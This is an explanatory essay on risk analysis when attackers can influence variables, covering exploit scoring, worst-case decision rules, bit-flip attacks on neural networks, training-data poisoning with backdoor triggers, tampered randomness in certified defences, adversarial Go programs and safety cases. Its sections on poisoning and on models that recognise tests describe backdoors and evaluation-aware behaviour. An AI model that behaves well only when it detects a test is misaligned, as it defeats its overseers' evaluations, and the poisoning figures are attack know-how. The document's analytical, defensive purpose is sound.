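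In the middle phase, the times between break-ins followed an exponential distribution. This distribution describes events that occur at a constant average rate, such as radioactive decays or the failures of a component that doesn't age. If break-ins come every four hours on average, the chance of getting through the next hour without one is 78%, however long it has been since the last one. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the usual methods of reliability engineering might work for this phase.

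In later data on detected intrusions, a log-normal distribution, which allows for more very long gaps, fitted the times between intrusions better than the exponential did. Each intrusion into a system also tended to take less time than the one before, so the rate wasn't constant. An analyst can still estimate a rate that changes in a regular way.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) similarly gives each published software flaw a daily probability that someone, anywhere on the internet, will exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, runs the system and tested its third version on scores from October 2023. Fixing every flaw with a score of at least 10% would have meant fixing 2.7% of all flaws and covered 63% of those that attackers went on to exploit. The common rule of fixing every flaw with a severity rating of 7 or more out of 10 would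 have covered 82%, but would have meant fixing 57% of all flaws. FIRST released a fourth version in March 2025.

Forecasts like these work because there are many attackers and most use whatever tools are available. Suppose 10,000 opportunists each have a 1% chance of trying a certain flaw in a given week, independently of one another. The expected number of attempts is 100, and the actual number will be between 80 and 120 in about 95% of weeks. A forecaster who predicts 200 will soon discover the error. If someone publishes a tool that makes the flaw easier to exploit, the number of attempts may triple within days, but the forecaster can see the increase and adjust.

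One determined attacker offers no such feedback. If the true chance of an attack is 1% a week, a year will pass without one 59% of the time, compared with 35% if the chance is 2%. A year without an attack is therefore weak evidence about which figure is right, and the attacker may change plans during the year anyway. The attacker might even prefer a flaw with a low EPSS score, since defenders are likely to have left it unfixed. The score forecasts the behavior of attackers in general, so a company can't rely on it to predict what its most dangerous attacker will do.

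The same difference affects recent attempts to quantify the risk of AI misuse. In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted reactor-style risk analysis to AI systems. In their method, assessors assign each harm a likelihood band and a severity band and record their evidence. That December SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of cyberattacks that use AI. The models break the risk down into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and language models simulating experts estimated how much AI would raise each factor, given its scores on hacking tests. Ordinary cybercrime supplies data for at least some of these factors.

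Biological attacks are much rarer, so forecasters rely mostly on judgement. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 experienced forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, or 0.4% if a set of safeguards was also in place. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study came out. Nobody can check the 1.5% in the same way. Comparing it with the 0.4% may still help a government decide whether the safeguards are worth having, provided the experts were right about how attackers would respond to them.

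### What minimax costs

A defender who distrusts all these numbers can use minimax, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss, but that can be very expensive. Suppose an attack would cost a city $1 billion, and a barrier that would certainly stop it costs $900 million. The worst loss is $900 million with the barrier and $1 billion without it, so a city following minimax would build the barrier whether the chance of an attack is one in two or one in a million.

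Minimax regret, another worst-case rule, leads to the opposite choice. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been. If the city builds the barrier and no attack comes, its regret is the $900 million it wasted. If it doesn't build and the attack comes, its regret is the $100 million that building would have saved. The city minimises its largest possible regret by not building. Neither rule uses probabilities, so a city that wants to avoid them needs some other reason to choose between the rules.

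The usual compromise is to apply minimax only over a limited range of probabilities. In the marshals example, the authorities might put the chance of a hijacking attempt between 5% and 25%. The worst case is then 25%, where keeping the marshals at home scores 82 and sending them scores 78, so the marshals should stay at home. If the range extends to 35%, the scores are 75 and 77, and the authorities should send them. The low end of the range makes no difference. The authorities still have to agree on the highest probability worth taking seriously, which may be no easier than agreeing on the probability of an attack.

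Limits on what an attacker can do have the same effect. Analysts of power grids often look for the worst damage an attacker could do by disabling k components. Suppose a town of 10,000 people has one power line and a city of a million has two, either of which can supply the whole city. If k is 1, the worst case is a blackout in the town, and a defender who can protect only one line should protect the town's. If k is 2, the worst case is a blackout in the city, and the defender should protect one of the city's lines instead.

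### Possibility instead of probability

Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, argue that analysis of attackers should measure the possibility of each event instead of its probability. The most plausible event gets a possibility of 1, and the others get lower values relative to it. Probabilities of separate events add up, but the possibility that at least one of several events will happen is the largest of their possibilities.

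Taking the largest value works when an attacker gets one attempt and already knows the best route. A hundred equally good routes are then no better for the attacker than one, whereas a hundred components that each fail by chance 1% of the time add up to a serious problem. The rule works less well when the attacker can retry or investigate, because extra routes then help.

Their example is a small power grid with three kinds of blackout. The operator can afford to eliminate one.

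| | Probability | Possibility | Energy not supplied (MWh) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal operation | 0.849 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate blackout | 0.10 | 0.12 | 15 |
| Large blackout | 0.05 | 0.06 | 20 |
| Severe blackout | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 1,000 |

An operator who wants the lowest expected loss should eliminate the moderate blackout, which cuts the expected loss from 3.5 MWh to 2 MWh. One who wants to make losses of 20 MWh or more as rare as possible should eliminate the large blackout. One who fears an attacker should eliminate the severe blackout, which cuts the worst-case loss from 1,000 MWh to 20 MWh. Eisenberg and Alderson conclude that no single measure will reveal everything that is wrong with a system, and that a decision based only on risk will have drawbacks that the analyst doesn't see.

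They got the possibilities in this table by dividing each probability by 0.849, so the numbers contain no new information about attackers. They do say that an event can have a low probability but a high possibility. For example, two distant components may almost never fail together by chance, but a saboteur could easily disable both. Presumably, the same experts who would otherwise have judged how probable the sabotage is would then have to judge how possible it is.

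The worst-case measure uses possibilities only to decide which events to consider. With a cutoff of 0.001, the severe blackout stays on the list, and the operator should spend the money on eliminating it. With a cutoff of 0.002, it drops off, so the worst case is the large blackout, at 20 MWh, and the operator should eliminate that instead. Eisenberg and Alderson warn that analysts set such cutoffs before they begin, so they may never find out that a slightly different one would have changed the decision.

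## What do experiments on AI systems show about random and chosen faults?

Researchers can copy an AI model many times, damage each copy and measure the result. They can also compare the damage from random faults with the damage from deliberately chosen faults of the same kind. Analysts can't check their estimates for a real power grid this way, because nobody can attack one a thousand times.

### Flipped bits

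Most modern AI models are neural networks, which consist largely of millions or billions of numbers called weights. A computer stores each number as a string of bits. Radiation or an unstable voltage can flip a bit by accident, and an attacker can flip one deliberately with Rowhammer, a technique in which a program accesses one row of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip.

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) compared random and chosen bit flips on six convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images, and four language models. In the random runs, up to 64 flips could land anywhere in the stored numbers. Median accuracy hardly changed on five of the six convolutional networks, and the language models became no better than guessing in at most 12.5% of runs.

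In the other runs, the flips landed only in a small group of numbers that the networks store with extra precision. The convolutional networks fell to the level of guessing within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs, and the language models did so within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs.

The difference arises because these networks save memory by rounding most of their weights to 8 bits, which limits how far one flip can move a weight. A few other numbers stay at higher precision because rounding them would reduce accuracy. In a convolutional network, these include the biases. The network adds each bias to every output of one channel, so a flip in a bias can distort the channel's entire output. A flip in a typical bias changed the network's raw output scores 65 to 12,000 times as much as a flip in a typical 8-bit weight, measured by the average squared change.

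Random flips rarely land on the sensitive numbers because the 8-bit weights account for over 99.96% of the bits in the language models and between 90.3% and 99.8% in the convolutional networks. The network that recognises spoken commands has the largest share of high-precision bits, and random flips damaged it most, in a third of runs. An engineer who tested the other five convolutional networks with random flips could correctly conclude that they tolerate radiation well.

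The flips in the damaging runs were random within the chosen group. The attacker only had to pick the group, but in a language model this choice makes each bit in the group more than 2,500 times as likely to flip. On a real computer, 16 weak spots in memory were enough for the median attack to reduce all four language models to 25% accuracy on a test with four options per question. Abumandour and colleagues also tried a defence that clips unusually large values inside the network. It didn't lower the attack's success rate on any of the convolutional networks, which already clip their values at nearly the same limits.

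Flipping a single bit can ruin a neural network's accuracy. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. They found only eight bits that would flip in the parts of the memory they tested, but a single flip cut an image network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, and all five networks they attacked fell below 1%. These networks stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, in which some bits set the number's scale. Flipping the most significant of those bits can make a weight 65,536 times as large.

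### When random flips are catastrophic

Random bit flips are sometimes harmful. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave each bit of the main weights in OPT-125M, a small language model, a 0.0003 chance of flipping. They counted the model as collapsed if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose above 100. This happened in 26 of 500 trials, or 5.2%, and perplexity reached 6,442 in the worst one.

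The 5.2% is the danger from all the flips in a trial combined. The model has about 85 million of these weights, or 680 million bits, so each trial contained roughly 200,000 flips. But when Liu and Chen examined some of the collapses, they found single bits that could cause a collapse alone.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how many such bits there are. Suppose a collapse happens whenever at least one of k critical bits flips. Then

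1 − (1 − 0.0003)^k = 0.052,

which gives k ≈ 178. That makes the failure set about 178 bits out of 680 million. One random flip would hit one of them about once in four million times, whereas an attacker who knew where they were could hit one every time. The true number may be smaller, because some collapses may have needed several flips together.

The critical bits that Liu and Chen traced all belonged to weights that multiply the same input. That input reached values of about 6, while its neighbours mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The effect of an error in a weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the same flip did about thirty times as much damage there. Liu and Chen's defence mixes the inputs so that no single one dominates, and adjusts the weights to match. With the defence in place, they saw no collapses in 1,000 random trials, and reproducing a known failure that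 had taken one bit flip took thousands.

The defence covers only the main weights. Abumandour and colleagues damaged language models through other numbers, which Liu and Chen left out of their tests.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. On the Nvidia graphics cards in the following experiments, each block of 128 data bits appears to have 8 check bits. The memory can correct one flipped bit in a block and can detect two but not correct them. It may treat three flipped bits as one.

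Error correction works well when flips are rare and independent. If each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping before the memory next checks it, a block of 136 bits has about a 1.4 in 10 million chance of one flip and a 9 in a million billion chance of two. A card with 48 gigabytes of memory has three billion blocks, so it would correct about 400 errors in that time, with a 1 in 36,000 chance of an uncorrectable error.

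Lin and colleagues assumed in 2025 that error correction was off, and it could have fixed every bit flip they saw. Nvidia recommended turning it on, although it can slow AI models by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of the memory.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the same type of card, about 7,000 times the 16 per gigabyte that three of them caused in 2025. If the flips land independently, the number of blocks with two flips grows with the square of the number of flips, so it rises by a factor of about 50 million.

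With error correction off, the researchers found 387 cases of two flips in one block across four cards, and two cases of three. Scattering the same number of flips randomly over that memory would produce about 350 cases of two, so the flips were nearly independent, as the designers of error correction assume. The attack caused uncorrectable errors mainly by making flips so common, and it didn't need to aim two of them at the same block.

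Lin and colleagues could turn on error correction for only one of the cards. On that card, they caused 94 errors that the memory detected but couldn't correct, and one that it didn't detect. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. At about one error an hour and 18 minutes per repair, the card would be unavailable for more than five hours a day.

In the undetected case, the memory treated three flipped bits as a single correctable error, changed a fourth bit and let the program continue. Even when an error was detected, programs could go on using the damaged data for up to 10 milliseconds before the card shut down. The researchers showed that either kind of error could let an ordinary program take control of the host computer, although detected errors allowed this only if another of the computer's protections was off.

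The attack caused no bit flips on tested cards with newer versions of the same memory or with two other memory types. Nvidia issued a security notice on August 21, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Administrators can also look for a sudden rise in corrected errors, though the card's count becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

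### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also damage a model by planting documents in its training data, a method called data poisoning. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where anyone can publish. The attacker often wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase, called the trigger, appears.

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters. They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. The documents were meant to teach the models a backdoor, which was to produce gibberish after a trigger. With 100 documents the backdoor didn't work, but 250 were enough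 at every model size.

| Size of model | Training data, in tokens (pieces of words) | Share taken up by 250 documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

A risk estimate based on the poisoned fraction of the training data would overstate how many documents an attacker needs. An analyst who assumed that an attack needs 0.1% of the data, the figure in an earlier study, would calculate 260 million tokens for the largest model, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Their experiment needed about one six-hundredth as many. The analyst would also wrongly expect larger models to be safer, on the assumption that more clean data dilutes the poison.

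More data can increase the risk even if the fraction of malicious documents stays the same. Suppose one document in a million on the web is malicious. A developer who collects 100 million documents gets 100 malicious ones, which was too few in these experiments. Collecting a billion would bring in 1,000, which would have been more than enough.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models may offset the dilution because they learn from fewer examples. The attacker may also benefit because ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they do little to teach the model a different response to it. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in a later stage of training, when the researchers taught an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger.

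Gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and the largest of these models was small by 2026 standards. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. An attacker might therefore need more than 250 documents to create a lasting backdoor.

For some kinds of harm, the fraction of training data that is poisoned is the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's general ability to predict clean text declines as that fraction grows. The decline was roughly proportional to a power of the fraction. They did not test backdoors.

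*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes attempts to shift a model's preferences by adding material to public discussions. The shift grew with the share of poisoned tokens. In a model with 65 million weights, preference for the attacker's chosen answer rose by 3.0 percentage points when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, and by 18.6 points when 0.1% were. Further training to follow instructions removed part of the effect and left the larger models less affected. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept under 15%.

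An analyst therefore has to decide which harm to estimate before choosing a measure. Data from random contamination may predict the general loss of quality well but be almost useless for estimating the harm from a backdoor, which leaves the model's ordinary performance unchanged.

### Tampering with a method's own randomness

Some defences add randomness on purpose. Small changes to an image, often too small for people to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. Randomised smoothing is a way to guarantee that no change below a certain size will do so. It works as follows:

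1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each.
2. Ask the network to classify every copy, and take the most common answer.
3. Calculate from the results a lower bound p on the probability of that answer under the noise.
4. Use p to calculate a certified radius, the size of change below which the most common answer will stay the same.

If the noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the radius is

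R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. With σ = 0.25, a p of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.06, and a p of 0.99 gives 0.58.

The guarantee covers both accidental changes and changes that an attacker chooses. It can be wrong only if the estimate of p is wrong, and the usual settings keep the chance of that below 0.1%. The noise works like the die the guard rolled to choose a door to watch, so it too must be an unaffected variable.

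Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with the program that generates the noise. Their most damaging attack made the noise lopsided by changing at most one bit in every 64. The network then often gave the same answer more consistently than it would with proper noise, so p came out too high. For 28% of the images whose classification stayed the same, the calculated radius was at least one and a half times the correct one. In the worst case it was 81 times too large. A ratio this large can occur when the correct radius is close to zero. In the example above, raising p from 0.6 to 0.99 makes the radius about nine times as large.

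An overstated radius matters because attacks become easier to find beyond the true radius. An earlier study found a successful attack 17% of the time within one and a half times the certified radius, and 53% of the time within twice that radius.

NIST publishes a suite of 15 tests for random number generators. When Dahiya and colleagues ran the suite on samples of a million bits, the most damaging version failed several tests. Two milder versions, which still overstated the radius by up to 18 and 6 times, were harder to detect. They usually passed on short samples, and NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for the relevant tests. With a million bits, three of the tests detected both versions.

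Short samples don't reveal the tampering because it barely changes the proportion of ones and zeros. For the version that overstated the radius by up to 18 times, the pass rates imply that about 49.85% of the bits were ones, which is too close to 50% to detect with 100 bits. But the altered bit decides whether the noise is positive or negative, so a tiny change in the average has a large effect on the result. Tests that flip random memory bits can also miss harmful faults, because most flips land on bits that don't matter.

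Testing the finished noise is more direct. Dahiya and colleagues checked whether 5,000 noise values followed a normal distribution. This check detected the version with the factor of 18 but not the one with the factor of 6.

In April 2022, NIST announced that it had decided to revise its SP 800-22 test suite (NIST, 2022), but the version on its download page dates from April 2010. *SP 800–22 and GM/T 0005–2012 Tests*, a critique of the suite and a similar Chinese standard, argues that even very weak generators pass easily and that NIST should withdraw the suite.

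Machine learning software has also been slow to change. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined widely used frameworks and libraries in *One RNG to Rule Them All* and knew of none that ran a full set of statistical tests on its random number generators. Some start their generators from a fixed piece of text or the computer's clock. If the clock is used, an outsider who can guess roughly when a server started may be able to work out the noise meant to hide people's private data.

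Prabhu and colleagues built a tool that finds insecure random functions in a program and replaces them while the program runs. The tool slows the program moderately, and continuously testing the random numbers slows it much more.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a system passes n tests without failing. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a record would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

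p ≈ 3/n,

so the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When Liu and Chen saw no collapses in 1,000 random trials of their defence, they could put the collapse rate below about 0.3% for random flips at the rate they tested.

The rule applies only when real conditions are drawn in the same way as the tests. If no situation is more than c times as likely in real use as it was in testing, the limit becomes 3c/n. No such c exists when an attacker can choose the situation freely, so the failure rate could be anything up to 100%, however many random tests the system has passed.

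KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, learned from tens of millions of games against itself. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but lost to human amateurs.

The winning program led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it, although the program didn't play Go well by ordinary standards. KataGo seemed not to detect the danger until it was too late. The trick was simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without computer help during play.

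If KataGo had won 1,000 games in a row against ordinary players, the rule of three would have put its chance of losing to another such player below 0.3%. That bound could be correct even if KataGo had a 97% chance of losing to the program that Wang and colleagues built.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: a version of KataGo that had already trained on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program in most games, usually with variations on the same ring. Testing against a known attack bounds the failure rate only for that attack. Gray Swan also found this when a stronger attacker broke into scenarios that had resisted the previous one.

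### Selection without an attacker

Test results can mislead in a similar way even when nobody wants the system to fail. Suppose a developer has 100 equally good versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest test score. Each score is the model's true ability plus a random error, so the highest score belongs to the version with the largest error in its favor. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, that score overstates the model's ability by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average.

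| Number of equal candidates | Average overstatement, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

For example, suppose 100 versions would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, and each takes a 400-question test. The standard deviation of a score is then about 2.3 percentage points, so the best of the 100 will score around 76% by chance alone.

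Real candidate models differ in ability, so the one with the best score is usually better than average. If true abilities vary as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck. The best score also overstates the winner's ability less when every candidate answers the same questions, because a lucky choice of questions then raises all their scores.

Selection also makes the rule of three unreliable. Suppose that 100 versions each fail 0.5% of the time, and the developer tests each one 1,000 times. Any particular version has only a 0.7% chance of passing every test, but there is a 49% chance that at least one version will. A developer who picks that version and applies the rule will report a failure rate below 0.3%, when the true rate is 0.5%.

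This is the same effect as trying many seeds for an elliptic curve and publishing one, except that the developer may be honest. New tests of the chosen version remove the bias, as long as the developer doesn't choose again whenever the results are disappointing. In this example, another 1,000 tests would produce about five failures.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a pump, an AI model might behave better because it is being tested. Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar style of question, and a model's behaviour can depend on these clues. The *International AI Safety Report* for 2026 found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

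This can happen without anyone planning it. If developers reward good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests, training may produce a model that behaves well mainly in those situations. The model then behaves differently in testing and in use, even if it gets the same kinds of questions in both.

A simple calculation shows how much this could weaken a clean record. Suppose that a model always passes the tests it recognises, and that in the rest it fails as often as it would in real use. Let u be the fraction of tests it doesn't recognise. After n tests without a failure, the 95% limit on the failure rate in real use is about

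3/(n × u).

With 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.3% if the model recognises none of them and 3% if it recognises nine tenths. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. Developers can look for signs of recognition in what a model writes, but a model may react to a clue without mentioning it, so they can easily overestimate u, the share of tests it does not recognise.

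## How can a safety analysis handle variables that an attacker may influence?

An accident rate or a clean test record describes only the conditions that produced it, and an attacker may create different ones. Analysts can still use the accident model's probabilities for the variables that an attacker can't affect and treat the rest separately.

### One model, two results

The analysis takes five steps:

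1. List the uncertain quantities in the accident model, with their probabilities.
2. Mark each one that an attacker could change, predict or observe, and say which attacker.
3. State the attacker's limits: what they can reach, how long they can wait and how many attempts they get.
4. Keep the probabilities of the unaffected variables. Give the others their worst values within the attacker's limits, using the bounds for partial influence where the attacker has only some control.
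5. Report the accident rate per year and the probability of failure in an attack as separate figures.

Suppose a chemical plant keeps a tank of toxic gas near a town. Gas reaches the town only if a valve opens when it shouldn't, the automatic shut-off and the water curtain that absorbs escaping gas both fail, and the wind is blowing toward the town. An attacker has broken into the plant's control network but can't enter the site. An open valve alerts the staff, so the attacker gets only one attempt.

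| Variable | Value for accidents | What the intruder can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valve opens | 0.02 per year | Open it |
| Shut-off fails | 0.01 | Disable it |
| Water curtain fails | 0.05 | Nothing, because it is mechanical |
| Wind blows towards the town | 0.2 | Wait for it |

The accident rate is

0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.000002 per year,

or once in 500,000 years. In an attack, only the curtain is still left to chance, so the probability of a release over the town is 5%. If the staff would find an intruder too quickly for the intruder to wait for the wind, it falls to 1%. For an employee who can also disable the curtain, it is close to 100%.

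If the curtain's 5% chance of failure comes mainly from days when it is out of service for maintenance, an intruder who can read the maintenance schedule can wait for one of those days, and the chance of failure also rises to nearly 100%.

The analyst would have to know how often attacks happen to combine these results into a single annual probability. Attacks would cause 25 times as many releases as accidents if there were one network attack every 1,000 years, but only 2.5% as many if there were one every million years. The plant's managers may be able to make a good decision without knowing the attack frequency. Suppose they can afford one of two extra shut-offs, both of which fail independently of the existing shut-off in accidents.

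| | Accidents per year | Release in a network attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0.000002 | 5% |
| Second shut-off on the network, fails 1% of the time | 0.00000002 | 5% |
| Mechanical shut-off, fails 10% of the time | 0.0000002 | 0.5% |

The networked device looks ten times better than the mechanical one if the managers consider only accidents, but the intruder can disable it along with the first. The mechanical device is better overall if network attacks happen more than about once in 250,000 years. The managers can probably agree that they do, even if they disagree wildly about the actual rate. If the choice were closer, they could use adversarial risk analysis or minimax.

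For larger systems, Draeger and Hahndel (2017), in *Simulation-based Unified Risk Assessment for Safety and Security*, propose a computer simulation that branches into every possible history. The program works backwards from the loss at the end of each history. It averages the branches where chance decides, takes the worst branch where an attacker decides, and takes the best where a defender decides. They worked out the rule for attackers and defenders only for systems with no randomness of their own, and simulating every history takes a lot of computing.

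### The design-basis threat

The analyst needs a source for the limits on what an attacker can do. In nuclear security, the regulator sets these limits in the design-basis threat, the attack that a plant must be able to withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public outline of this threat includes armed groups attacking from several directions, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and computer attacks, but the commission keeps the number of attackers and their weapons secret. Mock attackers test each plant's guards at least once every three years.

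A design-basis threat gives guards something definite to train for. It also divides responsibility, since the government is supposed to deal with any larger threat. The NRC left deliberate aircraft crashes out of its design-basis threat and covered them in the separate aircraft impact rule.

Attackers can exceed the specification. An earthquake can also be stronger than a plant is designed for, but stronger earthquakes are rarer, and a plant's inability to withstand them doesn't make them more common. By contrast, a group that learns a plant has prepared for five attackers can send six. This is a good reason to keep the number secret, although an insider may know it anyway.

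An analyst also learns little about larger attacks from a plant passing the test. Two plants might both stop five attackers, but six might always get through at one and hardly ever at the other. The analyst can find this difference by looking for the smallest attack that would succeed at each plant.

Cost can also influence the specification. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the way the NRC had revised its design-basis threat created the appearance that industry had influenced which weapons the threat included.

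### Levels of failure and levels of attacker

Industrial standards use a graded version of the same idea. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, and *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) explains that each is a target probability of dangerous failure. IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, also has four levels, but defines them by the kind of attacker.

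| Level | IEC 61508: chance of failing when needed | IEC 62443: what the system must withstand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Attackers with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specialist skills |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | The same, with extensive resources and high motivation |

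The matching numbers are misleading because a shut-off could fail only once in 50,000 demands and still have a password that anyone could guess. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) finds no simple correspondence between the two scales, except that security level 1 resembles ordinary safety work. More than half of that level's 41 requirements already appear in railway safety standards.

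Braband, who works for Siemens, argues that railways should not use probabilities for targeted attacks. Such attacks don't occur at random, and one newly discovered vulnerability can suddenly make past statistics useless. Safety authorities also find it hard to approve a system based on a subjective probability when lives are at stake.

He describes a German railway guideline that starts from the attacker instead. Engineers score a realistic attacker's resources and know-how from 2 to 4, and use a table to convert the two scores into a security level. They then subtract one level if the attacker would have to come to the site, if investigators could trace the attack, or if the attack could do little harm to safety. For an attacker with medium resources and knowledge of the particular system, the table gives level 3. The required level drops to 2 if that attacker would have to stand beside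 the track.

This avoids invented frequencies, but the railway and the safety authority still have to decide which attackers are realistic, which is a rough judgement of likelihood. Braband also acknowledges the criticism that the guideline concentrates on capability and may miss some attack scenarios, so he suggests checking the result against a list of scenarios.

An earlier draft of part of IEC 62443, which was rejected in a vote, tried to calculate the security level by scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) objects that these scores are only ranks, like the letters A to E, so multiplying them is meaningless. For example, a remote chance of critical harm scores 1 × 5 = 5, the same as the certainty of trivial harm.

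Car makers rate how feasible each attack is. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, gives three example methods for doing this. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, found that two of them give the lowest feasibility rating to every attack that needs physical access. An attack through an open maintenance port therefore gets the same rating as an attack on a key locked inside a hardened chip.

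The third method adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. For example, an attack on one particular chip might need specialised equipment but no inside knowledge.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
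| Car's owner, working out the method | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Car's owner, following a published method | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Repair shop, following it | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Thief, following it | 4 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low |

The chip is the same in every row. Breier and Hou found that a real type of attack, disturbing a chip with electromagnetic pulses, could likewise get any of the four ratings. Some of this variation is reasonable, since a thief has less time with the car than its owner. But if a company rates a chip only once, before anyone publishes an attack method, the rating will be wrong after one is published.

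Breier and Hou want engineers to assume that a component won't resist an attack until they have evidence that it will, such as a test result. Safety certification isn't enough evidence. Some car chips run the same program on two processors and compare the results to catch random faults, but researchers have induced harmful faults even in chips of this kind with the highest safety certification.

### Security in the safety case

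A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. In 2013 Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud proposed "security-informed" safety cases, on the principle that a system that isn't secure isn't safe. They started with existing safety cases and asked how security would change them.

In the invented plant, one claim might be that the shut-off works 99 times out of 100, supported by test records. A security-informed case would also claim that the controller still runs the program that passed the tests, and that nobody can replace that program without the staff noticing. The attackers who reprogrammed the TRITON plant's safety controllers would have made the claim about the tested program false without changing the test records.

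Such a case also goes out of date faster. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) notes that security arguments must accommodate faster change than safety arguments do. The plant therefore needs to decide in advance what would reopen the case, such as a newly published flaw in the controller.

Safety cases are well established for cars and medical devices, and *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) reports growing interest in using them for security. ISO/SAE 21434 explicitly requires cybersecurity arguments, according to *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024). The railway standard for safety cases has a subsection on unauthorised access, and Braband suggests putting the security argument there so that security specialists can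 certify it separately.

Certifying safety and security separately can miss conflicts between them. A locked door keeps burglars out but may trap people in a fire. If the fire alarm unlocks the door, a burglar can set off the alarm to get in. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) uses the locked-door example to compare 14 methods that model accidents and attacks together. Most merge existing accident and attack models. None has a new way to represent how safety and security interact, or a new measure of the trade-off between them.

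The fault trees and attack trees being merged differ even in their basic arithmetic. If any one of three independent events is enough to cause failure, and each has a 10% probability, a fault tree gives a 27% probability of failure. An attack tree usually takes the largest of the three values, 10%. Taking the largest value, like using Eisenberg and Alderson's possibility measure, suits an attacker who has one attempt and chooses the best route, but not one who can try all three.

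### Making a variable harder to influence

Designers can sometimes prevent an attacker from influencing a variable. The attack on hash tables described earlier worked because the attacker knew the formula that assigns keys to bins. A program can pick a secret number when it starts and mix it into the formula. With a suitable formula and 10,000 bins, any two keys the attacker sends have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a bin. Ten thousand keys form about 50 million pairs, so on average at most about 5,000 pairs collide, rather than all 50 million as in the original attack.

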